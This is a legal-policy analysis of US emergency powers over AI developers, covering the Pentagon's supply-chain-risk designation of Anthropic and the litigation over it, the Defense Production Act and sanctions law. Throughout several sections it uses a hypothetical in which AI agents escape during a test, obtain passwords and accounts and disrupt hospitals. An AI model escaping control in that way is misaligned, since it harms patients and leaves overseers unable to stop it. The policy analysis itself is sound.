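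Anthropic answers that the Pentagon could have gone to another supplier, and that Anthropic was offering to help it switch. The company had stated its limits openly in terms the Pentagon had accepted, and the Pentagon had given it a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic produced evidence that it had no way to do either, and the government largely abandoned the point, conceding that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

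The Pentagon's conduct also makes the danger hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract that "we are very close here". From April, the government was discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, for cybersecurity and other sensitive work.

Refusals remain a serious worry for future models, since Anthropic could train the next version differently. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, and the record contains no explanation of why those tests would miss a change. The worry is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which everyone agreed it could do, but a much weaker reason to forbid an aircraft maker to use Claude in its civilian business.

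### Two courts and two results

Anthropic sued in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California granted a preliminary injunction, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under section 4713 while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning, which balanced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict. A court would probably strike the same balance in the first days of an AI attack.

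In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair process before penalising it. Retaliation was much easier to prove because Michael's memorandum had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for concern. Lin also held that the designation under section 3252 was unlawful because Anthropic did not meet that law's definition of a supply-chain risk. She rejected a separate claim based on the separation of powers.

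The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result a month later under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude's design when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. They did not think the law required a bad motive, and said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, which concerned a different law. They also rejected Anthropic's retaliation and due process claims.

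Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading fits the statute's other verbs better, since sabotage and malicious interference are things a supplier hides from its customer. The majority's reading could cover any developer that trains its models to refuse some requests, as all the leading developers do. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

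On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing by the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

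If the decision stands, the Secretary of Defense could use section 4713 to punish a developer after the hospital accident by removing its models from military systems within days. But he could not use that law to stop the developer's tests or training runs, or to switch off agents that had already escaped.

### Claude on its existing terms

The DPA's power over Anthropic would have depended on what Hegseth demanded. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, analysed the possible demands the day after the ultimatum. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, though he acknowledges the government's better arguments in the article.

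The Pentagon could almost certainly have used the DPA to get more access to Claude, or to get it sooner, on terms the Pentagon had already accepted. This would have been an ordinary rated order. Anthropic would have had little to object to, because it would have received its normal price for a product it already sold, and the order would not have changed anything Claude or the company said.

An order like this could be useful after the attack on the power grid, because the usage policy already allowed offensive cyber operations. It would not have ended the dispute, since the two limits would have stayed in place.

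### Claude without the usage limits

Rozenshtein thought Hegseth most likely wanted the same model without the contractual limits. The government could argue that this is the same product, with the same weights, on different terms. The president can allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, and removing a restriction on use could be one of them.

Anthropic could argue that it may refuse the order because the limits are part of the service and of its regular terms of sale. The government would reply that those terms were not fixed, since Anthropic had already loosened them for the military. But Anthropic had kept these two limits in its Pentagon policy throughout. In any case, the Commerce Department could override the refusal.

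Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, told Rozenshtein that neither side had a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein leans slightly towards the government because the allocation power is broadly worded. But the power is largely untested, and under the major questions doctrine courts hesitate to find sweeping powers in unclear statutes. The government would have a stronger case if it needed one specific operation during an attack than if it wanted a permanent right to every lawful use.

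A speech objection to the order would be fairly weak, because Anthropic's limits mainly govern what a customer does with Claude, and selling a tool does not usually mean endorsing every use of it. The objection would be stronger if Anthropic could show that officials issued the order to punish its criticism, as it showed about the ban in its California case.

Property law probably wouldn't stop the order either. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes property for public use, so an owner's usual remedy is money. Anthropic would be paid for access to Claude, and to get more it would have to prove that losing control over how Claude is used had caused it a further loss.

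### A retrained Claude

An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be much harder to defend. Retraining produces a new model that replaces the old one, so the government would be demanding a product that Anthropic does not make. Anthropic could refuse on that ground, again unless Commerce overrode the refusal.

The DPA's definition of services includes the development of a critical technology item, so the government can argue that it covers retraining a model. Homeland Security and FEMA have also taken the view that they can make companies accept contracts for products those companies don't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, disagrees, arguing that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to give the government that power. General Motors' ventilator work does little to settle the point, since it began before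 the order.

The closest court precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders to support their own proceedings. One federal magistrate judge refused, saying that the government wanted an authority "that Congress chose not to confer". Rozenshtein rightly says that the government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which does let it compel companies. But Apple's central complaint, that the government wanted it to undo the security of its own product, would easily apply to an order to remove a model's safeguards.

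Anthropic could also argue that training a model involves choices about what the model should express, and that the order would force the company to express values it rejects. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects such choices. The property objection would again be mostly about money, but the amount would be larger because the company would have to devote computing time and engineers' work to a model it did not want.

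After the hospital accident, a president would probably want the opposite change, stronger safeguards, but the same doubts would apply. He could buy a safer version for the government if the developer already sold one, but other customers would still have the old model. To protect them too, he would have to use the allocation power to forbid the developer from supplying the old model until it fixed the problem, and that would raise the same objections as using the power to halt a training run.

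### The reported Nvidia plan

In November 2026, Pentagon leaders reportedly considered threatening again to use the DPA, this time to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Huang had resigned on 12 November after reports about his private life, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Three days later, the Washington Post reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the Act, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*.

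The DPA does not let the president choose a company's chief executive. The reported idea was to threaten to make Nvidia move production to less profitable military projects. A Pentagon official denied all of it, saying in Hindustan Times' *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law* that the conversations "never happened" and that neither Hegseth nor his deputies made such a proposal.

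The evidence on both sides is thin. The Post relied on three unnamed people, according to *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, a summary on the gaming site Attack of the Fanboy. The official who denied the story was also unnamed. It's unclear whether the proposal reached President Trump or Vice President Vance. The Free Press Journal reports that Nvidia's board did not see the discussions as a threat, according to a person familiar with its thinking.

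Officials had reason to care who ran Nvidia, because the US military and much of the economy depend on its chips. The officials in the Post's account believed that Huang's leadership was vital to national security, and they were free to tell the board so, but choosing a chief executive is the board's job. Officials may order chips that the military needs, but an order really meant to hurt Nvidia until it rehired Huang would be an abuse of the Act. A judge would find that purpose hard to detect if officials kept their reasons private and had some plausible use for the chips.

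### Whether a doubtful threat works

Rozenshtein argued before the deadline that the threat only had to be credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour, so Hegseth did not have to win in court. Yet Anthropic refused within two days, even though disobeying a DPA order can be a crime. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms before the ultimatum, so the DPA threat cannot explain their agreement.

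Nvidia's board did what the administration wanted, but there is no good evidence that the DPA was the reason. Trump spoke to the board himself, and Vance assured it that the administration did not consider Huang a security risk. The board was also under pressure from the markets.

The threat helped Anthropic in court. Lin cited it as evidence that the government did not really regard the company as a saboteur, because Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential just days before he blacklisted it.

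The ban hurt Anthropic more than the DPA threat did. The company told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Nine months later, courts were still reviewing the ban. A developer that relied more heavily on government work might have given in.

A DPA threat might work better in a real crisis, when the government wanted something for only a few days. Bullock expected that a company facing a formal order would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to block it. A court can sometimes do that within days, but by then the government might have finished using the model, for example to defend the power grid. Retraining a model takes longer, so a company ordered to do that would have a better chance of getting the order blocked before it finished.

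## Reports, money and industry agreements: the rest of the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) also lets the president demand information from companies, pay them to build capacity, and protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate under government supervision. After the hospital accident, he would probably want information first, because he could not sensibly decide what to order until he knew which agents had escaped and what they could still do.

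### Information under section 705

Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* allows him to require reports, make a company keep records, inspect its books and premises, and question its staff under oath. The information must be, in his judgement, necessary or appropriate for enforcing or administering the Act. In 2003 Congress added that he may use the power to study whether US industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department has long used section 705 to require companies to answer its surveys of defense industries.

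President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, used the same power to monitor a new technology as companies developed it. It required developers of very large models to report to the government on their training, cybersecurity and safety test results, as Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) describes.

The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. No publicly known model had reached that level in 2023. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, because officials feared that such models could help someone make a biological weapon. Companies also had to report any large computing cluster, meaning fast-linked machines in one data centre that could in theory perform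 10²⁰ operations per second.

In the earlier example, if each of the cloud provider's 100,000 chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, the whole site just reaches the cluster threshold. The developer renting 40,000 of those chips has a theoretical maximum of 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, but training runs achieve only part of the maximum. At an assumed 40 percent, or 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, the run would pass 10²⁶ operations after about 6.25 million seconds, or 72 days. The government would have learned of the run sooner, because the order also applied to companies that showed an intent to develop such a model.

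Companies had to report safety results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The order listed help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. The last is close to what happens in the domestic-accident case.

Commerce surveyed developers in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The rule would have required companies to report each quarter whether they had done any training or cluster-building above the thresholds, or planned to within six months. Commerce would then have sent them detailed questions to answer within 30 days. The department had not finished the rule when President Biden left office.

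### Whether the 2023 order stretched the Act

Free-market groups and some Republicans objected that Congress wrote the DPA to help the government get things made, but the order used it to regulate. Section 705 lets the government demand information to administer the Act, yet the government was not placing rated orders with the developers or financing them. Requiring quarterly reports with no end date also looked more like supervising an industry than studying it.

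The administration replied that the armed forces would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know who could build them and whether they were secure and reliable. Section 705 expressly covers studies of industrial capacity, and it mentions reports and record-keeping without limiting how often the government can request them.

The reply is convincing for questions about computing capacity and the protection of model weights, which any study of a defense industry would cover, but less convincing for a safety test of a chatbot that the military may never buy. No court decided the matter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty but left section 705 unchanged.

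### What a new order could demand after an accident

A president responding to the hospital accident would have a stronger case than Biden had, because getting the hospitals running again would count as national defense. If officials also placed rated orders for computing to restore the hospitals, they would need information to administer those orders.

The president could demand the logs of the failed test, a list of the agents still running, and the passwords and accounts the agents had obtained. He could order the developer to preserve its records and take sworn testimony from the engineers who ran the test. He could also ask other developers whether they were running similar tests. A threshold based on training compute would be a poor guide, because the accident happened during testing and a model trained with well under 10²⁶ operations might do the same damage. It would make more sense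 to cover any test in which agents can reach outside networks.

Officials could subpoena one company almost at once. They must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data, but both steps can be quick. A regulation covering every developer normally requires at least 30 days for public comment. The U.S. Code allows a temporary regulation without that delay if the responsible official finds that urgent and compelling circumstances make the comment period impracticable.

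If the company ignored a subpoena, the government would have to ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court could punish further refusal as contempt. Wilful refusal is also a crime and carries the same maximum penalties as disobeying a rated order. Inspectors might need a warrant to enter a data centre if the company refused to let them in. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally needed one.

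Companies can ask the government to keep the information they hand over confidential. Officials may then publish it only if the president determines that secrecy would harm the national defense. The president might well determine this after an accident, since other developers could have the same flaw in their own test systems.

According to the Congressional Research Service, H.R. 7688, the House bill to renew the DPA, would bar the president from using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, which it defines to include anything whose disclosure could cause substantial embarrassment or inconvenience. Many users' conversations with an AI model would meet that definition, and investigators might need them to find out what triggered the agents' behavior.

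Section 705 would not let the president stop the test or switch off the agents. He also might not be able to use it if the Act lapsed. Its own wording keeps it available for two years afterward, but the Act's expiry clause does not list it among the exceptions.

### Paying for capacity under Title III

Under Title III, the government can pay for production capacity that it cannot get by having its orders filled first. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) describes the tools: loans, guarantees of private loans, purchases, commitments to purchase, subsidies, and equipment that the government installs in private factories. Companies can decline any of these.

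Before making a purchase or commitment under section 303, the president must personally determine in writing that the item is essential to the national defense, that US industry is unlikely to provide it in time without help, and that the deal is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need. He must also notify two congressional committees of the shortfall. If the total for one shortfall would exceed $50 million, he has to wait 30 days after giving notice, and Congress must pass a law authorising the larger amount. Loans above $50 million require notice and the same wait, but no separate law.

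A president can waive all the section 303 requirements during a national emergency. Read literally, the law allows this even during an unrelated emergency, such as the one declared after 11 September 2001. A president can also waive the requirements without an emergency if he determines that he must act to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense.

Waivers have become routine. President Biden used one for supply chains in February 2023. President Trump signed another for the Pentagon on 13 February 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Presidential Waiver of Statutory Requirements Pursuant to Section 303* (2026), and invoked the waiver power again in each of his energy determinations that April. H.R. 7688 would abolish the waiver power. It would also end the need for a separate law and raise the $50 million threshold to $100 million. A president could then spend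 more without asking Congress, but would always have to give notice and wait.

### How much money there is

A waiver provides no money. Section 303 leaves in force the law that forbids agencies to spend more than Congress has appropriated, so in a crisis the president could spend only what was already in the DPA Fund or other suitable accounts.

Congress gave the fund between about $50 million and $80 million a year from 2014 to 2019. Since fiscal 2020 it has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities, but $10 billion of that was for the pandemic. The fund can carry over no more than $750 million of uncommitted money at the end of a fiscal year, not counting money appropriated during that year. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for DPA work in fiscal 2027. However, the stopgap act keeps most federal programmes at their 2026 funding levels until 11 December, according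 to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026).

The most obvious source of money is the $1 billion that Congress set aside in July 2025, which is available until 30 September 2027. Its supporters intended it for fossil fuels but did not write that limit into the law, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). A president could therefore try to spend whatever is left on AI.

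Much of this money may already be committed. In March 2026 President Trump authorized the Secretary of Energy to offer financial incentives to energy producers, and in April he signed determinations for several kinds of energy, including natural gas and grid equipment. By late October the Energy Department had announced up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants, $75 million for a coal export terminal, $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline. These total up to $592 million. If the $150 million for fuel refining announced on 22 October came from the same source, about $258 million would remain.

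Roll Call points out that several of these announcements came shortly before the midterm elections, in places where Republicans faced difficult races. A president handing out AI money could favour his allies in the same way. If he had waived the requirement for written findings, Congress would have little to check his choices against.

### Chips, power and data centres

Title III would be a poor way to get chips in the first weeks of a crisis. At an invented price of $40,000 each, buying the 50,000 chips in the earlier example would cost $2 billion, while using them for 30 days under a rated order would cost $72 million. With $258 million, the government could buy 6,450 chips.

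Title III could do more for chip supply over several years. The government might persuade a manufacturer to build a new factory by committing to buy its output for up to ten years. Title III generally supports businesses in the United States and Canada, and in some circumstances Australia and the United Kingdom, so Taiwan's chip factories would not qualify.

The president has already done some of the preparation for electricity. His April determination names transformers, transmission lines and conductors as essential to the national defense. The Energy Department could use it to pay for replacement grid equipment after the foreign attack, or to improve the supply to data centres outside a crisis. But building would still take time. The Virginia and West Virginia project should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity over two years. The refining plan would also be slow. *Trump to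 use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, a CBS News report, cites experts who said that refineries were already running at full capacity and that extra capacity would take months to bring into use.

Section 303 lets the government install equipment it owns in private facilities. With a cloud company's consent, it could put its own chips in the company's data centre and keep them for emergencies, which would avoid taking chips from other customers in each emergency. The section also covers moving commercial research into defense use quickly, which could include adapting an AI model to protect the grid.

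The Pentagon has gone further and bought part of a company. In July 2025, the rare earth mining company MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock. The company said the purchase relied on section 303, although the section does not mention shares. A struggling AI company might welcome a similar investment. H.R. 7688 would forbid any DPA share purchase that left the government with 15 percent or more of a company's equity.

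Under Title III, the government could restrain a developer only by agreement. For example, it could pay for stronger protection of model weights on condition that the developer gave inspectors access to the site. A developer with plenty of private money could refuse.

### Agreements between rivals under section 708

Antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors that limit competition. Section 708 gives companies a defence when they cooperate under an agreement that the president initiates and the government approves. The Congressional Research Service notes that Section 708 does not expire when most of the Act does.

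Under the U.S. Code, the president must first find that circumstances could directly threaten national defense or the programmes that prepare for it. He can then consult companies about an agreement, or delegate the consultation to a Senate-confirmed official. At least ten days before approaching the companies, the official must consult the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law. The official also needs the Attorney General's permission to approach the companies.

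The official chairs the meetings, and the Attorney General and the FTC's chair attend or send someone. Normally the government must give seven days' public notice of each meeting and let interested people in, though it can close meetings that deal with secrets. It must also keep a full transcript.

An agreement takes effect only after the official certifies that it is necessary and sends it to Congress. The Attorney General must also consult the FTC's chair and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The FTC cannot block the agreement. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it, and the Attorney General or the official in charge can end it at any time.

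To claim this legal protection, a company has to prove that it followed the rules and that its conduct was within the agreement. It loses the protection if it acted in order to violate antitrust law, so two developers who used a meeting about escaped agents to fix their prices would not be protected. Section 708 also covers the discussions needed to draft an agreement, as long as the companies follow its rules, so they can talk before the Attorney General approves the final text.

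### The munitions agreements of 2026

President Trump made the required finding for munitions on 11 June 2026, in the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination and Delegation of Authority Under Section 708* (2026). He cited limited production capacity and fragile supply chains, and authorized the Secretary of War (his administration's name for the defense secretary) to arrange the agreements. Under the determination, the secretary must still consult the Attorney General and the FTC and get the Attorney General's approval.

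Solid rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems are among the parts in shortest supply, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Michael Cadenazzi, a senior Pentagon official, called the agreements "a way for us to communicate and leverage industry" (The Washington Times, 2026).

The preparations had already taken nine months, according to Defense Daily. The pandemic agreement on medical supplies took less time to set up but was still slow for an emergency. President Trump delegated the authority on 27 March 2020, and the agreement took effect on 17 August.

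If an event damages or destroys critical infrastructure and the president personally determines that a specific agreement is necessary, the statute lets the official skip the ten-day consultation. The Attorney General must still approve the agreement, so this would save only days in a process that took months for the earlier agreements. To move much faster, the Justice Department and the companies would need to have a draft ready before the crisis.

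### Could rival developers agree to slow down?

Suppose that after the hospital accident three frontier developers want to agree not to start any training run above 10²⁷ operations for six months. Without section 708, they would risk antitrust liability, because agreements between competitors to hold back a product are a standard antitrust concern. Courts have been unsympathetic to safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument.

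Section 708 may be broad enough to cover the promise. Until 2009 it covered agreements to develop preparedness programmes and expand production. Congress then changed it to cover agreements "to help provide for the national defense", which includes protecting critical infrastructure. A pause while developers fixed the flaw behind the accident could serve that purpose. The Attorney General could also reasonably find that a weaker arrangement would fail, since each developer might stop only if its rivals did.

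However, the section's heading still refers to expanding production capacity and supply, and its best-known uses were meant to increase production of medical supplies and munitions. The Attorney General and the FTC must also monitor each agreement to protect competition. The three developers would have the best chance with a short pause tied to a known danger, because an open-ended promise to develop AI more slowly would be much harder to justify.

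Some developers' leaders have called publicly for a slower pace, but only the president could initiate the agreement, and a president who wanted US companies to move faster would have no reason to. Participants must also be reasonably representative of the industry, so a private arrangement between two market leaders might not qualify. Joining would be voluntary, so a developer could stay out and keep training, and its rivals might then give up the pause to avoid falling behind.

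Section 708 would also give a developer that did join a defence to a customer's claim for breach of contract if the developer delivered a model late mainly because it was carrying out the agreement during an emergency. The developer would still have to do what it could to limit the customer's losses.

The section is much better suited to pooling effort. After the hospital accident, developers could share technical fixes, lend engineers and divide up the work of finding the agents. After the foreign attack, they could compare signs of the stolen model's activity and agree who would supply computing to the grid's defenders. Much of this would be lawful anyway, because companies can usually exchange security information without restricting competition. The defence would be most useful if the companies wanted to divide up customers or decide together whose orders to delay.

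### Which uses each mechanism suits

Section 705 is the most useful of the three for restraint, although it only gives inspectors and investigators access. Title III is mainly for mobilisation over months or years. Section 708 is also mainly for mobilisation, but it could be used for restraint in an unusual way, by letting competitors agree to stop together.

| Mechanism | Restraint | Mobilisation | Foreign punishment |
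|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705 | Inspect tests and demand records | Find out who has computing capacity | Gather evidence about an attacker |
| Title III | Attach safety conditions to money a company accepts | Pay for chips, power and data centres | No direct use |
| Section 708 | Approve a joint pause that developers want | Coordinate engineers, computing and repairs | No direct use |

None of these powers lets the president penalise a foreign state. But in the foreign-attack case he could use section 705 to demand a US cloud company's customer records and find out who had rented the computers running the stolen model. That could give him the evidence of a foreign source he would need to impose sanctions.

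## Sanctions and frozen transactions: the International Emergency Economic Powers Act

If there were evidence that an AI attack came from abroad, a president would most likely use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). It lets the president freeze property and forbid transactions in which foreigners have an interest, both on the day he signs the order. Presidents rely on IEEPA more than on any other emergency statute. It was the only or main law behind 65 of 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act, according to a count cited by the Institute for Law & AI.

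IEEPA is much harder to use against a US developer. The threat must come largely from outside the country, and Congress exempted most trade in information from the Act. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act does not authorise tariffs, and the Court's reasoning would affect any attempt to use IEEPA as a general law for controlling AI.

### What the Act allows

Section 1701 of the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* allows the president to use these powers only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, with its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The threat must be the one named in his emergency declaration, and a new threat needs a new declaration. The emergency that President Trump declared in August 2026 concerns foreign-made grid equipment, so it would be a poor basis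 for punishing a state that attacked the grid with a stolen AI model. But Treasury could immediately use the emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama declared in April 2015, which later presidents have renewed.

Section 1702 lets the president "investigate, block during the pendency of an investigation, regulate, direct and compel" or "nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". These dealings include acquiring, holding, using, transferring, importing and exporting the property. Treasury reads "property" to include bank balances, shares, contracts and services. An order binds anyone under US jurisdiction, so it can bar an American cloud company from serving particular customers.

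The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2019) traces IEEPA to the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which Congress widened in the 1930s to cover domestic as well as international transactions, even in peacetime. When Congress wrote IEEPA in 1977, it left out the power over purely domestic transactions. A president would need that power to stop an American company from training a model on American chips for American customers.

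The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 added the power to freeze property during an investigation, according to the notes in *IEEPA* (2010), a compilation of the statute. This power would be well suited to responding to an AI attack, because investigators may suspect a company days or weeks before they can prove anything.

In practice, the president signs an order that describes whom it covers and delegates the work to an agency. For sanctions, this is usually the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which publishes the names of those covered. Banks and other companies must then freeze any property they hold that belongs to anyone named, and report it within ten business days. For technology, it is usually the Commerce Department, which moves more slowly because it has to write rules first.

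A freeze also covers any company in which sanctioned owners together hold at least a half stake, even if Treasury never names the company. Suppose Treasury sanctions the military institute that ran the attack and the investment fund that paid for it. If the institute owns 30 percent of an AI company and the fund owns 25 percent, the freeze covers the company because their combined stake is 55 percent.

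The penalties are far heavier than the $10,000 fine in the Defense Production Act. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A cloud company that sold $30 million of computing to a sanctioned developer could owe $60 million, even if it did not know who the customer was. A wilful violation is a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

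The Act requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before using its powers, to report to Congress immediately after using them, and to report again every six months, but none of these requirements delays an order. If a sanctioned company sues, the government can show the judge classified evidence that the company never sees.

### Punishing the foreign attackers

In the foreign-attack case, Treasury could start by using the cyber emergency Obama declared in 2015. His order covers foreign cyberattacks that harm critical infrastructure and large thefts of trade secrets, so the attack on the grid and the theft of the weights would each qualify. Treasury could sanction the intelligence agency responsible, its officers and the companies that supplied its servers.

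Congress has also authorized sanctions for this kind of theft. Section 1708(b), which the Center for American Progress describes, lets the president freeze the property of foreigners who engage in or benefit from economic espionage in cyberspace against US technology. Including those who benefit is useful because the hackers may be soldiers with no property abroad, but the company that received the weights would have customers, suppliers and bank accounts.

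The administration has already moved towards sanctions on AI companies without waiting for an attack. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened them in July 2026, and International Business Times' *American AI Companies Have Accused Chinese Counterparts Of Stealing* (2026) reports that the complaint was the alleged theft of American models. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over alleged theft of AI trade secrets, including Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, founded by former Google employee Linwei Ding, and a venture capital firm that funded it. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) adds that a jury convicted Ding in January and a court overturned part of the conviction in August, but sanctions do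 not require a conviction and can stay in place if one is overturned.

A full freeze on a large foreign AI developer would close its US bank accounts and bar American companies from selling it chips or cloud computing, investing in it, processing its payments or carrying its app. Many foreign banks would drop it too, because they need access to dollars. China would probably retaliate. It expressed "firm opposition" to the October sanctions, and on the same day it threatened "all necessary measures" over a US order removing DeepSeek's models from civilian federal agencies.

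If the attackers' company had published its model's weights, a freeze could not remove the copies already on American computers, and the Act's exemption for information might block a ban on further downloads. The DeepSeek order avoided the exemption because it covered only the government's own systems.

Freezing property leaves the owner with legal title. To take it permanently, the president needs a separate power, which he has only during armed hostilities or after foreigners have "attacked" the United States. He can then confiscate the property of any foreigners, including governments, that he finds planned, approved, assisted or joined in the hostilities or attack. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* lists a March 2003 order in which President George W. Bush used this power against Iraqi government property.

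It is unclear whether a cyberattack would allow the president to confiscate property. The text requires that the country has been "attacked" but does not say "by armed force", so the president's lawyers could reasonably argue that a cyberattack qualifies if the grid failed and people died. A theft of model weights alone probably would not qualify. Confiscation is also the IEEPA power best suited to mobilisation, because the government may use confiscated property for the benefit of the United States. If the attacking state owned a data centre in Texas, the president could take the chips and use them to help defend the grid.

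### How well cyber sanctions have worked

Sanctions have a poor record of stopping government hackers. Treasury sanctioned North Korea's Lazarus Group in September 2019, but in February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The United States sanctioned Russian technology companies in April 2021 after Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into federal agencies through SolarWinds software. Hackers from the same service still got into Microsoft's corporate email in late 2023.

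Sanctions have had more effect on criminals who rely on payments. After Treasury sanctioned Evil Corp, a Russian ransomware gang, in December 2019, victims had a strong reason not to pay it, because paying could break the law. The security company Mandiant reported in 2022 that hackers linked to the gang had switched to another group's ransomware, probably to hide who they were. The sanctions cost the gang money and made its work harder, but it continued to operate.

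The best evidence that threatening sanctions can work comes from China in 2015. That summer, US officials signaled that they were preparing to use the new cyber order against Chinese companies. In September, President Xi agreed with President Obama that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking. FireEye, another security company, found that successful Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply by mid-2016. But the decline had begun in 2014, before the order existed, and FireEye also cited Chinese military reforms and US indictments as possible causes.

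These cases can't settle whether sanctions prevent attacks, because nobody can know how many would have happened without them. But they suggest that a state willing to black out an American city would not stop because Treasury froze some accounts. Sanctions are more likely to help slowly and indirectly, through the companies that supply the state with chips, cloud computing and talent, which have foreign business to lose.

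### Foreign technology in US networks

Presidents have also used IEEPA to keep foreign technology out of American systems. In May 2019 President Trump declared an emergency over foreign-made information and communications technology, which lets the Commerce Department forbid transactions in that technology that pose an undue risk. Commerce issued its first ban on a named company five years later, in June 2024, when it prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. Kaspersky soon left the US market. Commerce could use the same power against a foreign developer's AI service, and a second case should go faster than the first.

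The grid order of August 2026 follows this model. It currently covers foreign entities tied to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, according to Mondaq's *Trump Executive Order Targets Foreign-Sourced Bulk-power Equipment, Expands Department Of Energy Authority* (2026). The equipment covered includes batteries, inverters and industrial control systems, along with their software. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Declares National Emergency To Secure U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026), the Energy Department may be able to block or unwind a deal before it finishes its rules if it makes the required findings. After an AI attack that entered through a foreign-made inverter, officials could therefore order utilities to isolate that model of inverter, but they would have to consider whether doing so would endanger the power supply.

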